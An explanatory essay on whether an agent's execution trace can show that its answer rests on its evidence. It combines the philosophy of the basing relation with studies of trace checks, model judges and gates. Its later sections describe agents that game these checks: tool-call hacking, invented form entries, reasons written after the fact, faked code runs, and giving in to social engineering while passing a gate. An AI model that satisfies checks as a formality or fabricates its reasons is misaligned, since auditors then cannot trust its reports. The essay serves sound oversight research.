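# Can an Execution Trace Show That an Agent's Conclusion Rests on Its Evidence?

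## What does it mean for a conclusion to rest on evidence?

An execution trace is the record of one run of an AI agent: the actions the agent took, what each action returned, any reasoning it wrote along the way, and its final answer. Engineers read traces to find out where a run went wrong, and auditors read them to reconstruct what an agent did. Both often also want to know whether the agent reached its conclusion because of the evidence it looked at. An agent can open all the right files and then give an answer that doesn't depend on them. Whether its trace would show this depends partly on what traces contain and partly on what it means for a conclusion to rest on evidence. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, call this connection the basing relation and have argued about it for decades. Here, an agent's "conclusion" means the answer or verdict it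 submits, and doesn't imply that the agent believes anything.

### Agents and their traces

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model together with software that lets it do things it cannot do on its own, such as open a file or query a database. The software developer Willison's definition, in *What is agentic engineering?*, is that agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The software sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools, such as a search engine or a program that reads files. When the model's reply includes a request for a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model submits an answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that each turn of such a loop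 generates more data that could be relevant to the next turn. By the end of a long run, the model has received a lot of text, and perhaps only some of it matters to the answer.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this pattern. Its agent answered questions using Wikipedia and had three actions: search for a page, look up a phrase on that page, and finish with an answer. Between actions it could also write a "thought", which was reasoning in ordinary language. A thought becomes part of the text that the model reads at the next step, but it changes nothing outside the model and returns no result.

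A compact notation for a whole run comes from Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, a study of agents that analyse biological data. Let $x$ be the task and $E$ the data that the agent can inspect. At each step the agent takes an action $u_i$, such as running a piece of code, and receives an observation $o_i$. After $n$ steps it gives an answer $a$:

$$\tau = (u_1, o_1, \dots, u_n, o_n), \qquad o_i = \mathrm{Exec}(u_i, E), \qquad a = \pi_\theta(x, \tau)$$

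The middle expression means that each observation results from executing an action on the data. The last expression means that the answer is a function of the task and everything that happened in the run, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the model that training has set. The data can affect the answer only through the observations. But $\theta$ carries what the model learned before the run, and the formula does not fix how much each input counts. A function can give the same output whatever the value of one of its inputs. The record of the run is $\tau$ followed by $a$, together with any thoughts the agent wrote down.

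Real traces can hold much more. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of the field by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists instructions, search queries, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, operations on the agent's memory, intermediate claims, messages between agents and final responses. Such records can also be very accurate. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions by running simulations, the researchers stored every message, tool call and tool result. They rebuilt the agents' input files from 5,773 complete traces and ran the simulator again 11,007 times. In 5,009 of the runs, they could compare the last repeated simulation with the stored report; 4,971 matched exactly, and the rest differed only in the order of their lines. They could also tell from the logs whether an agent had seen the correct value and whether it had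 then chosen the matching option.

An agent can see a value and give the matching answer for some other reason. An ordinary trace doesn't show whether the value led to the answer, because that step happens inside the model and isn't recorded. The order of entries doesn't show this either, since one step can follow another without depending on it. Wang and colleagues leave "came after" out of their list of relations between the parts of a run for this reason. They note that a log can record that one agent sent another a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it.

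Written reasoning looks more promising. In 2022, Yao and colleagues thought people could inspect an agent's reasoning to understand the basis of its decisions. Wang and colleagues are much more cautious. They regard the reasoning in a trace as another output of the model, not an observation of the computation behind the answer. An agent may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

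### Two jurors

Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, describes two jurors who hear the same substantial evidence that a defendant is innocent. The first juror concludes from this evidence that the defendant is innocent. The second remains undecided. Being superstitious, he consults his horoscope, which advises him to see the best in people that day, and so he too comes to believe that the defendant is innocent.

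Both jurors are right and have good reasons for what they believe, but only the first believes it for those reasons. Philosophers say that someone has propositional justification for a claim when they have good enough reasons to believe it, and doxastic justification when they believe it for those reasons ("doxastic" comes from the Greek word for belief). As Silva and Oliveira observe in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, a person can have the first kind without believing the claim at all. The superstitious juror is in that position between the end of the trial and the moment he opens his horoscope. Afterwards he believes the claim but still lacks doxastic justification.

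The second juror does not base his belief on the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines basing as the relation that holds between a reason and a belief if and only if the person holds the belief for that reason. The reason need not be a good one, so the juror's belief is still based on something, namely the horoscope. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a guide to the philosophical literature, gives a similar example in Bobby, who expects to meet an old friend again because he read it in a fortune cookie. The guide contrasts him with Jessie, who has some groundless beliefs caused by a brain lesion. The lesion explains why Jessie has these beliefs, but she has no reasons of her own for them, whereas Bobby has a reason, though a poor one.

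Basing a belief on good reasons may not be enough to justify it either. Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, imagines two jurors in a murder trial who know the same damning facts about motive, threats, eyewitnesses and fingerprints. Miss Proper sees that these facts make guilt overwhelmingly likely and concludes that the defendant is guilty. Miss Improper draws the same conclusion from the same facts, but she thinks they make guilt likely because of her reading of tea leaves. Turri argues that her belief rests on the evidence, but that she does not hold it justifiedly because she has used the evidence badly. Likewise, showing that an agent's diagnosis rests on the error log would leave open whether the agent read the log sensibly.

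What does it take for a reason to be the one for which someone believes something? There are three main kinds of answer:

- On the causal account, a belief rests on a reason when the reason causes the belief, or keeps it in place, in the right sort of way.
- On the doxastic account, a belief rests on a reason when the believer takes that reason to be a good one for holding it.
- On the counterfactual account, a belief rests on a reason when the reason caused it, or would have caused it in suitably different circumstances.

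Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes the dispositional account, a relative of the counterfactual one. On this account, a belief rests on a reason, roughly, if the person would be disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. Moore follows the causal account and calls it dominant. The superstitious juror is an easy case for the causal account because the trial evidence left him undecided, so it did not produce his belief. He is also an easy case for the dispositional account, since he would presumably keep the belief if he forgot the trial and remembered only the horoscope.

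### Asking the question without assuming beliefs

All of these accounts are about beliefs, and it is not obvious that language models have any. Moore argues that basing is a relation between mental states, so on his view, if an agent has no mental states, nothing in it is based on anything else.

Researchers have found several ways to proceed without settling this. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 differently framed questions and decisions about each of a set of cases, such as whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. They then checked whether a single number, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict its responses. It predicted the most capable models' responses with high accuracy. They conclude that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what such models do, and leave open whether being predictable in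 this way amounts to having a belief. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs". Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies the idea of basing directly to language models, using functional tests for his terms. He holds that the findings are informative whether those terms apply "genuinely" or merely "as-if".

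For traces, it is even simpler to consider the submitted answer instead of the agent's belief, and its observations instead of its reasons. We can then ask whether an observation made a difference to the answer, and whether the agent would have answered differently had the observation been different. Zhang and Li define their central notion in this way. They call an answer "evidence-grounded" if it stays the same when an edit to the data doesn't change which answer the data support, changes to the new answer when the data come to support a different one, and changes or comes with a warning when the data no longer support any answer.

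The causal and counterfactual accounts apply to agents with little change. The doxastic account is harder to apply because it requires something like a belief about one's reasons, and the closest thing in a trace is the agent's written explanation of its answer.

### Why a right answer is not enough

Where an answer came from matters even when the answer is correct, as one of Zhang and Li's runs shows. They asked an agent which gene in a dataset identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, after deleting the correct answer, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but answered PECAM1 anyway, calling it the only option left, and received full marks on the benchmark.

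The answer was fine as general biology but worthless as a report on that dataset, because the agent would have given it whatever the dataset contained. An answer that ignores its evidence is right only if the case matches what the agent would have said anyway, and people usually ask an agent to examine data because they think the case might be different.

Agents can also act without decisive evidence. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested three agents on 43 cases, with one decisive record made unavailable in each. The agents acted less often than when they had the record, by 37 to 45 percentage points, so it clearly had some influence. But they still acted in about half of the runs they completed without it.

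Prior knowledge is not a fault, because an agent needs it to interpret a log file, just as a good engineer does. Zhang and Li ask whether an agent's answer remains responsive to the evidence supplied in the run. They do not penalise an agent for having known the answer in advance, since its answer may still be responsive to that evidence.

### Three agents and an outage

Suppose a company's website went down over the weekend, and the company asks an agent whether Friday's update caused the outage. The agent opens the change log, which lists the update, and then the error log, which shows the first failures a few minutes after the update went live. It answers yes. In the notation above, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the actions of opening the two logs, $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the logs' contents, and $a$ is "yes".

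Researchers already set agents similar tasks. In the *DataTrace* (2026) benchmark, agents search for the root cause of a fault. One of its scores measures how much of the relevant evidence an agent inspected, but its developers recognise that an agent can inspect that evidence without its diagnosis depending on it.

Suppose the company asks three agents the question. Each opens the change log, then the error log, and answers yes. None writes anything else, so the three traces are identical.

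Agent A bases its answer on the logs. If the logs had shown a different cause, it would have said the update was not the cause, and if they had been empty, it would have had no basis for saying yes.

Agent B would say yes whatever the logs contained. Perhaps its training left it with a fixed tendency to blame the most recent update. It opens the logs because agents given this kind of task open logs. Like the superstitious juror who sat through the whole trial, it encounters the evidence but doesn't base its conclusion on it.

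Agent C already had enough reason to answer yes before it opened anything. For example, it might have known that similar updates had repeatedly brought the site down. It would still have answered yes if the logs had been empty, but it would have answered no if they had shown that the failures began on Thursday, before the update.

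## What do structural checks on a trace test?

A structural check tests which steps occur in a trace, in what order, and with which fields filled in. It doesn't test whether the evidence influenced the answer. Agents A, B and C left identical traces, so a structural check must give all three the same result. But it can distinguish them from a fourth agent, D, that answered yes without opening either log.

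Engineers were using such checks long before language models. In runtime verification, a program monitors another system as it runs and compares the events with a written specification. *The Secret Life of Traces*, by Ancona, Daoui and colleagues, points out that this method monitors the observable execution, not how the system's internal state changes. Checks on agents mostly concern the order of the steps, the places the agent searched, the identifiers in its answer, and the reasons it wrote down.

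### Order

The company with the broken website might insist that an agent open the error log before it answers. Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, can express this exactly. Let $c$ be true at a step where the agent submits its conclusion, and let $\ell$ be true at a step where it opens the error log. The rule is:

$$\neg c \;\mathsf{W}\; \ell$$

The sign $\neg$ means "not", and $\mathsf{W}$ is an operator with the name "weak until". Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a reference list of common rules in this notation, gives its definition:

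$$p \;\mathsf{W}\; q \;=\; (\mathsf{G}\, p) \,\lor\, (p \;\mathsf{U}\; q)$$

Here $\mathsf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at every step, and $p \;\mathsf{U}\; q$ means that $q$ holds at some step and $p$ holds at every step before it. The formula means that the agent submits no conclusion until it has opened the error log, and if it never opens the log, it never submits one.

Agents A, B and C pass, because they open the error log at step 2 and answer at step 3. Agent D fails, because $c$ is true at its first step and $\ell$ is never true. An agent that gives up without answering also passes, since weak until does not require $\ell$ to ever be true. A company that also wants an answer needs a second rule.

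In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write rules of this sort for agents that use tools. To show why the rules are needed, they compare two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. Both runs end with the same correct answer, but the agent searched and read files first in one run and retrieved nothing in the other. Comparing only the answers would miss this difference. The rules can also refer to what a tool returned, so the company could require that the returned error log was not empty.

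Software can enforce some of these rules during the run. It can test $\neg c \;\mathsf{W}\; \ell$ each time the agent proposes a step, and stop the agent from answering too early. But if the rule is that every search must eventually lead to a citation, a violation can't be detected until the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez tested enforcement on seven models, with tasks that needed between 2 and 50 tool calls. Without enforcement, every model did worst on the overall order of steps. In one setting, the software blocked a rule-breaking call and gave a warning, but allowed the same call if the agent repeated it. Five of the seven models then followed the procedures more closely. A harsher setting, which ended the run after repeated violations, gave the worst results for four of the seven, because the agents had no chance to recover.

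### Coverage and claims of absence

A coverage check compares the places an agent searched with a list of places it had to search. If the company's list holds the change log and the error log, agents A, B and C searched both and pass. If the list also holds the hosting provider's status page, they searched only two of the three places and fail, although their runs have not changed. Somebody has to write the list, and the quality of the result depends on how well they do it.

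Coverage matters most when an agent reports that something does not exist. Suppose an agent says that no other change went live on Friday. One log entry could prove it wrong, but to show that it is right, the agent has to look everywhere such a change would appear.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) turns this into a rule for agents that answer questions about a company's records. The rule is part of a "contract", a machine-readable statement of what the agent must check, which evidence it may use, and what limits of time and access apply. The software drafts the contract by recording an ordinary run of the agent, and a person then corrects the draft. The contract doesn't prescribe a sequence of actions. But if the correct answer is that nobody wrote a report after an incident, the agent must both give that answer and have searched the places where the report would be.

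Each run receives an answer score, for whether the answer matches the known truth, and a trajectory score, for whether the agent gathered its evidence as the contract requires. The combined score is:

$$S_{\text{adj}} = (w_a S_{\text{answer}} + w_t S_{\text{traj}})\,(1 - v)^2$$

For questions about absence, the answer has weight $w_a = 0.3$ and the trajectory has weight $w_t = 0.7$. The violation rate $v$ measures how often the agent's tool calls broke the limits on time and access, for example by opening a record that the person in the question wasn't allowed to see. The last factor is squared, so a violation rate of one half cuts the score to a quarter.

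Flynt tested an agent on a simulated company with 72 people and 22,530 logged events. One question was whether a page involving an employee, Jamie, had appeared on the company's internal wiki on a certain date. The contract listed eleven items to search, including the page itself, but the agent never opened that page. It answered that no such page existed, citing a meeting and a different page. Flynt gave two other models the question and the written answer and asked them to grade the answer. Kimi-K2.6 gave it 0.9 and ChatGPT-5.5 gave it 0.85. GroundEval gave the answer 0.000 and the trajectory 0.273, for a combined score of 0.7 × 0.273, or 0.191.

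This contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because the zero is the answer score, which comes from comparing the answer with the truth and not from the trace. The two judges had neither the truth nor the trace. Kimi-K2.6 credited the agent with checking all the wiki activity on that date, although the judge had no way to confirm this. The judges could evidently infer very little from a fluent answer about where the agent had looked, but they might have done better with the trace.

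Flynt's overall results are a stronger reason to check the search as well as the answer. On the 39 questions about absence, a model with no access to the records had an average answer score of 0.487, close to chance. The same model scored 0.359 with access. Someone who saw only the answers might have guessed that the ones given without access came from the agent that had searched.

### Identifiers and stated reasons

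A third kind of check takes the identifiers in an answer, such as file names, entry numbers and figures, and looks for each of them in what the tools returned. Elkoussy and Perez write it as:

$$\forall e \in \mathrm{ent}(a):\; e \in \mathrm{out}(\tau)$$

Here $\mathrm{ent}(a)$ is the set of identifiers in the answer $a$, and $\mathrm{out}(\tau)$ is the set of identifiers that appeared in tool outputs during the run. The formula requires every identifier in the answer to have appeared in a tool output.

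In the outage example, the bare answer "yes" contains no identifiers, so even agent D passes. The company would do better to ask for the entries behind the answer. If an agent then replied that failure F-318 came 4 minutes after update U-72, the check would look for both entry numbers and catch an invented one. It would also flag the 4 if the logs gave only clock times, even though the agent had correctly subtracted one time from another. And it would accept F-318 even if that entry recorded an unrelated failure, such as a broken printer. Wang and colleagues note that someone has to read the entry and the answer together to judge whether the entry supports the answer.

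Some developers also require the agent to write down why it is acting. The Epistemic Agent, a tool for coding agents, runs a command only if the agent also supplies a type and a reason. The agent chooses from seven types, including collecting information, testing a hypothesis, verifying finished work and making a lasting change. The right type depends on the agent's situation as well as the command. For example, running software tests counts as testing a hypothesis when the agent expects a particular failure, and as verifying when it is confirming finished work.

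The tool rejects a command if the type is missing or not on the list, or if the reason is shorter than 20 characters. For a hypothesis test, the reason must state the belief and the observation that would refute it. Software can also compare the type with the command, and reject a command that deletes files if the agent labelled it as collecting information. Agents A, B and C wrote no reasons, so this tool would have stopped all three at the first step. To open the error log as a hypothesis test, an agent would have to write something like "I believe the update caused the failures. A first failure on Thursday would refute this."

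Reasons like this can help a reader. In one run, a model wrote that it expected a summary to count four customers, when its instructions implied seven, so the mistaken belief was on record before the final test failed. But the tool's designer acknowledges that a reason is only the agent's own claim about its intention. A model can write a plausible reason for a bad command, and the designer does not expect such shallow tests to stop a model from deliberately making up its reasons.

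### Simple checks and model judges

All of these checks are crude. An alternative is to have a capable language model read the whole trace and give a verdict. In *ContractEval*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They started with ten written procedures, for jobs such as customer service and aircraft inspection, and 200 records of runs that followed them correctly. They then made six faulty copies of each record, each damaged in a different way, for instance by removing a required step or swapping the order of two steps. This gave them 1,200 faulty records and 200 clean ones.

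GPT-5.4 judged these records using a description of the required steps and their dependencies. It caught nearly all faults of four kinds, including extra actions and wrong decisions, but it passed 157 of the 200 records with a missing step and 185 of the 200 with swapped steps. When it had the trace but not the full description, it passed 150 and 186, so the full description made almost no difference to whether it noticed these two faults.

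Singh and colleagues' own method pairs each required step with a recorded step and then compares their order. These two faults disturb the pairing or the order, and the method caught all 1,200 faulty records. But the researchers had supplied correct descriptions of both sets of steps, so this result shows only that the matching works. When GPT-5.4 had to extract the recorded steps from the text, the method still flagged every faulty record but also 25 of the 200 clean ones. Models were much worse at extracting the full set of required steps from a written procedure. The best of the four found 55 per cent of them, so for now people probably have to list those steps.

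Model judges may be more reliable when they answer narrow questions. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) wrote yes-or-no checklists for 20 research tasks, with questions such as whether the agent had used a search tool to find a racing calendar. GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, agreed with human annotations at least 94 per cent of the time. The study was small, but the checklists revealed problems that a reader of the final answer would miss, including an agent that pretended to run code. In the same task, another agent scored 97 out of 100 for following the procedure but got the answer wrong because it was mistaken about which drivers to count.

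*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested an even simpler check on customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop, using tasks from the tau2-bench benchmark. Some customers asked for things that company policy did not allow, and the agent was supposed to refuse. The check compared whether the task called for a change to the company's database with whether the agent made one. In a sample of 120 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 11 forbidden changes. The check caught all 11, a GPT-4.1-mini judge missed all 11, and a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, missed 6. When given the policy document, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right.

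Part of the simple check's success was guaranteed, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task did not call for one, and the check uses that same fact. The reviewers found 53 conversations in which the agent had wrongly made or withheld a change, or botched one, and the check missed 29 of them. In most of those 29, the agent made a change that the task did call for but got its content or timing wrong.

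### What a failed check establishes

Passing a structural check is weak evidence that an agent's conclusion rests on its evidence, since the agent can take the required steps as a formality. Failing a check can be much stronger evidence that it does not. For example, Agent D never opened the error log. In Zhang and Li's notation, its answer is a function of the task $x$, the run $\tau$ and the trained parameters $\theta$. If none of these contains the log's contents, then different contents would not have changed any input to the answer, so the answer cannot rest on the log.

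Wang and colleagues describe the general relation behind this argument. The documents and tool outputs that a step depended on are always among those that the software supplied to it:

$$\text{depended on} \;\subseteq\; \text{supplied}$$

A step can depend only on documents it received, but it may receive ten and depend on one. This is why a trace can rule out dependence on a document much more easily than it can confirm it.

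The argument holds only if the record is complete and has not been falsified. Flynt warns that a log of tool calls leaves out anything a developer put into the agent's instructions beforehand. Wang and colleagues found no mention of protection against tampering in the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed, so a reader has to trust whoever keeps the log.

Second, the content must not have reached the agent by another route. D might have received a message quoting the error log, a search result showing its first lines, or a note saved from an earlier run. Its answer could then rest on the log's contents even though D never opened the log. An agent that never opened a well-known manual may also have learned its contents in training, which a trace of the run won't show.

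How much a failure shows also depends on the check. If an agent submitted its answer before it opened the error log, what it read there can't have affected the answer. If it never searched the deployment records, its claim that no other change went live may be true, but it doesn't rest on a search of those records. An identifier that appears in no tool output is harder to interpret, because the agent may have invented it, remembered it, taken it from the question or worked it out. A missing reason shows the least, because an agent can act on evidence without writing down that it did.

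### A gate with an incomplete record

Im's study gives an example of a check that works from an incomplete record. Im ran 2,160 conversations, three quarters of them with "gates", which are checks that run before the agent changes the database. A second model read a digest of the conversation and decided whether the evidence in it met the policy's conditions. The weakest gate recorded any objection and let the change go ahead. The middle one gave the agent up to two chances to revise, then let its last attempt through. Only the strictest gate blocked a change that still failed.

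Without gates, the agents made forbidden changes in 60 of 540 conversations (11.1 per cent), and 58 of the 60 were in the airline tasks. Im found no statistically significant fall with the strictest gate. In the shop tasks, which had almost no forbidden changes to prevent, the gate may have done harm. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, 17 conversations went from a right outcome to a wrong one when Im added the gate, and 4 went from wrong to right. This difference was also not significant after Im corrected for the number of tests.

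To find the cause, Im traced two of the shop conversations. The digest given to the gate covered the last 20 messages, with only the first 800 characters of each. If that was too long, it kept only the last 8 messages. In the first conversation, a customer wanted a legitimate change to an order. The order's status was at character 950 of a tool's output, so the digest left it out. The gate rejected the change five times, mostly on the ground that the conversation did not confirm that the order was still pending, and the software then ended the conversation. In the second, the customer had proved their identity early on, but the shortened digest left those messages out. The gate treated the customer as unauthenticated, and the agent gave up after three rejections.

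Both times, the full record contained a fact that the digest left out, so the gate treated it as missing. Such cuts were common in the shop, where 59 per cent of tool outputs ran past 800 characters, compared with 28 per cent at the airline. But Im calls the digest only a candidate cause of the gates' poor results, and did not measure how much of them it explains. The digest would better explain the rejected requests in the shop than the forbidden changes at the airline, because a gate that loses supporting evidence should block too many changes, not too few.

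## How can an agent pass the checks without using the evidence?

Agent B opened both of the company's logs, but it would have blamed the update whatever they contained. Its trace passes the order check and the coverage check, and would also pass the identifier check if the agent copied a few entry numbers into its answer. Researchers have found other agents that similarly consult evidence without using it. Some of the causes are how people train agents and the forms they ask agents to fill in.

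### Settling on an answer first

An agent may have an answer before it searches, and search only for support. B might guess that Friday's update was to blame, then look for the update's number in the error log. The search still comes before the conclusion, as the order rule requires. B could also satisfy a contract like Flynt's, which lists what an agent must search but doesn't test whether it already had its answer. If B then cited the log, this would be an after-the-fact citation, because the log did not help produce the answer.

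*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured how far search agents rely on what they already know. The researchers first tested agents without tools on BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require long web searches. One model, MiniMax M2.5, still answered 44.5 per cent of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The researchers then gave agents a search engine and traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, that information came from the model's own reasoning, not from a retrieved document, in more than half of the queries.

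An agent can start its search from a hypothesis and still base its conclusion on the evidence. A doctor orders a test for the disease she suspects, and her diagnosis can still rest on the test if a negative result would change it. Search results clearly had some effect on these agents. When the researchers removed every document that supported a right answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones, the average score was 6.2 per cent, compared with 26.1 per cent for the same models with no tools. If the agents had submitted the answers they already had, they would have scored about the same both times. They seem to have used their own guesses to decide where to look, and often dropped a right guess when they found no support for it.

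The guess can also come from the user. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on questions about invented people and events, so the agents were unlikely to know the answers beforehand. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy then fell by 43.5 percentage points, and the rate at which its searches found documents contradicting the suggestion fell by 55.5 points. Qwen3-Next's searches found such documents almost as often as before, but it opened them less often. Three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

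Some decisions form before a model has written any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, to predict whether the model would call a tool. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the model called a tool than to one where it didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Using activations from before the model wrote any reasoning, the classifier scored above 0.9 for both small models they tested, on both benchmarks.

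They then altered the activations to reverse the decision, which succeeded in up to 79 per cent of cases. The model often wrote reasoning that justified its new decision. In one example, a user asked for a song when the only available tool was a volume control. The model at first explained that it couldn't play music, but after the alteration it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

These were decisions about whether to call a tool, not final answers. Not all models decide this early. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model trained to reason about whether to intervene in a conversation. Before the reasoning began, a classifier could predict the decision from the activations with an AUROC of only 0.664, barely above the 0.631 it achieved from the text alone. With reasoning switched off, the AUROC at the same point was 0.997. The model apparently formed its decision during the reasoning.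 An ordinary trace doesn't include activations, so it wouldn't show whether a model decided early or late.

### Ignoring the results

An agent can also open a document and ignore it. In 135 of the 200 runs where Xiao and Yu gave MiniMax M2.5 a wrong suggestion, it opened at least one document that contradicted the suggestion. It still gave the suggested answer in about 45 per cent of those 135 runs. This figure may be slightly too high, because it counts any wrong answer that mentioned the suggested name.

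Making agents look at more evidence did not reliably improve their accuracy. Xiao and Yu told the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary documents 7.0 percentage points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. GLM-5 opened them about as often as before, and its accuracy rose by 30.1 points. A structural check can count the documents an agent opened, but in this experiment the count was a poor guide to how well the agent used them.

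When a search returned evidence for the right answer, *LiveBrowseComp* checked whether that evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer over the next three rounds. For the four models tested, it appeared between 25 and 32 per cent of the time.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 25,000 runs in which agents worked on scientific tasks, such as identifying the ions in a solution. A language model labelled each step of the traces, for instance as gathering evidence or updating a belief. In 68 per cent of traces, the agent obtained a result and went on without incorporating it, and in 71 per cent it never updated a belief.

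These figures may overstate the problem. An agent whose first idea was right may have nothing to revise. The three models also included GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Agents ignored results most often in routine procedures (82 per cent of traces), where some results perhaps needed no comment. Both studies judged the use of evidence by what the agents wrote, which isn't a reliable guide to what influenced their answers.

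### How training can reward the formality

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many questions, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, give a common form of the score:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1 - \lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ measures whether the agent followed the required format, including well-formed tool calls, and $R_{\text{answer}}$ measures whether the final answer is correct. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the format counts. Neither term measures whether the agent used what the tools returned.

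Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2 and each term is either 0 or 1. Suppose also that the format requires at least one search, and that the search always returns the right answer. The rewards are then:

| What the agent does | It already knows the answer | It doesn't know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without searching | 0.8 | 0 |
| Searches and ignores the result | 1 | 0.2 |
| Searches and uses the result | 1 | 1 |

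When the agent already knows the answer, it earns an extra 0.2 for searching but nothing more for using the result, so training on these questions teaches it only to search. The agent is rewarded for using what it finds only on questions it can't answer from prior knowledge.

If the agent knows the answers to a share $p$ of the training questions, it earns $0.2 + 0.8p$ per question on average by ignoring the results and 1 by using them. The difference is $0.8(1 - p)$, which is 0.4 when the agent knows half the answers and 0.08 when it knows nine tenths.

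An agent can even score higher by ignoring the search results. Suppose it knows 95 per cent of the answers, but misleading results would make it abandon one in ten of them. It would then score 0.924 on average by using the results and 0.96 by ignoring them.

Ma and colleagues call it "tool-call hacking" when an agent earns high rewards by meeting the format requirements and answering correctly, while its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. A well-formed trace can't settle whether an agent is doing this, because the trace can have the right form with or without that dependence.

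The Proof-of-Use paper examines whether DeepResearcher, a search agent trained with format and answer rewards, passes the checks without using its evidence. When retrained with more tools, the agent made 94.6 per cent of its calls to web search and 3.2 per cent to the tool that opens web pages. The paper interprets this as a sign of hacking, though an agent can favour one tool and still use its results. Stronger evidence comes from a test that replaced the text of tool results with the single word "content". The agent still wrote that it had found the information it wanted. The paper gives one example of this and reports that the pattern was consistent. Its training method, also called Proof-of-Use, adds rewards for citing the evidence and depending on it.

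### Filling in the form

A form can produce empty compliance on its own, without training that encourages it. *PhantomFill* (2026) tested what models do when a required field calls for information that the evidence doesn't contain. In one task, the model received a social media post with counts of 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. The form required it to enter the sentiment of the replies, and it invented an answer in all 40 trials. GPT-5.5 and nine smaller models invented answers every time when the form had required fields and no way to report missing evidence.

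Whether GPT-5.5 invented an answer depended heavily on the form's design. When every field accepted "insufficient_evidence", GPT-5.5 chose it every time. It invented a sentiment in 20 out of 20 trials when it had to pick one from a list, but in the 20 trials where the form required a customer quotation, it always wrote a disclaimer instead of inventing one.

A company that wants to know whether its agent has evidence should let the agent answer that it has none. If a form asks which log entry shows the cause of an outage and offers only entry numbers as options, an agent that found nothing relevant would have to pick one anyway. Its completed form would look the same as one from an agent that had found the cause.

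A free-text field lets an agent admit that it has no evidence, but a shallow check won't detect the admission. The Epistemic Agent, the tool that makes coding agents give a reason of at least 20 characters, would accept "There is no evidence for this" as the reason for most commands.

### A gate that passed everything

*Evaluation Theater*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, shows that an agent can pass a completeness check even after being manipulated into changing its verdict. The researchers simulated a pipeline for security operations, the work of watching an organisation's systems for attacks, with a gate that scored how completely an agent's output addressed the evidence. Across eight leading models, agents changed their verdicts in 193 trials. The change was legitimate in 144 of these, while in the other 49 the agent gave in to social engineering, which means manipulating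 someone into doing what they shouldn't. The gate gave all 193 a perfect score and blocked none.

Before looking at the gate's result, someone who picks one of these trials at random has a 144 in 193 chance, or about 75 per cent, of picking a legitimate change. After learning that the trial passed, they can update this figure with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{legitimate} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{1 \times 144}{1 \times 144 + 1 \times 49} = \frac{144}{193} \approx 0.75$$

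The two 1s are the pass rates for legitimate changes and capitulations. Because they are equal, a pass leaves the probability that a change is legitimate at 75 per cent. If the gate had passed all 144 legitimate changes but only 10 of the 49 capitulations, a pass would have raised that probability to 144 in 154, or about 94 per cent. The 75 per cent reflects the mix of trials in the experiment and does not measure how often real agents give in to manipulation. The gate might still catch an agent that leaves evidence out, but it found none in these 193 trials.

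Some agents wrote down their suspicions but still changed their verdicts, which the researchers call "recognize-but-capitulate". A person reading the output could have noticed the suspicion, but the gate didn't take it into account.

The researchers also built an index from signals in the content that the gate ignored. Its AUROC was 0.934 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.899 to 0.966), which means it would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of one legitimate change and one capitulation about 93 per cent of the time. The gate gave them all the same score, so it would do no better than chance. To use the index as a gate, a developer would have to choose a cut-off score, and the AUROC alone doesn't determine how many legitimate changes that cut-off would block.

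The index shows that the content of the outputs held information that the gate discarded, but not that the legitimate verdicts rested on the evidence. An agent might change its verdict whenever anyone asks it to. When the request happens to come with good evidence, the index could group the change with the legitimate ones, even though the agent would have made it without the evidence. Like the superstitious juror, the agent would have reached a well-supported verdict for another reason.

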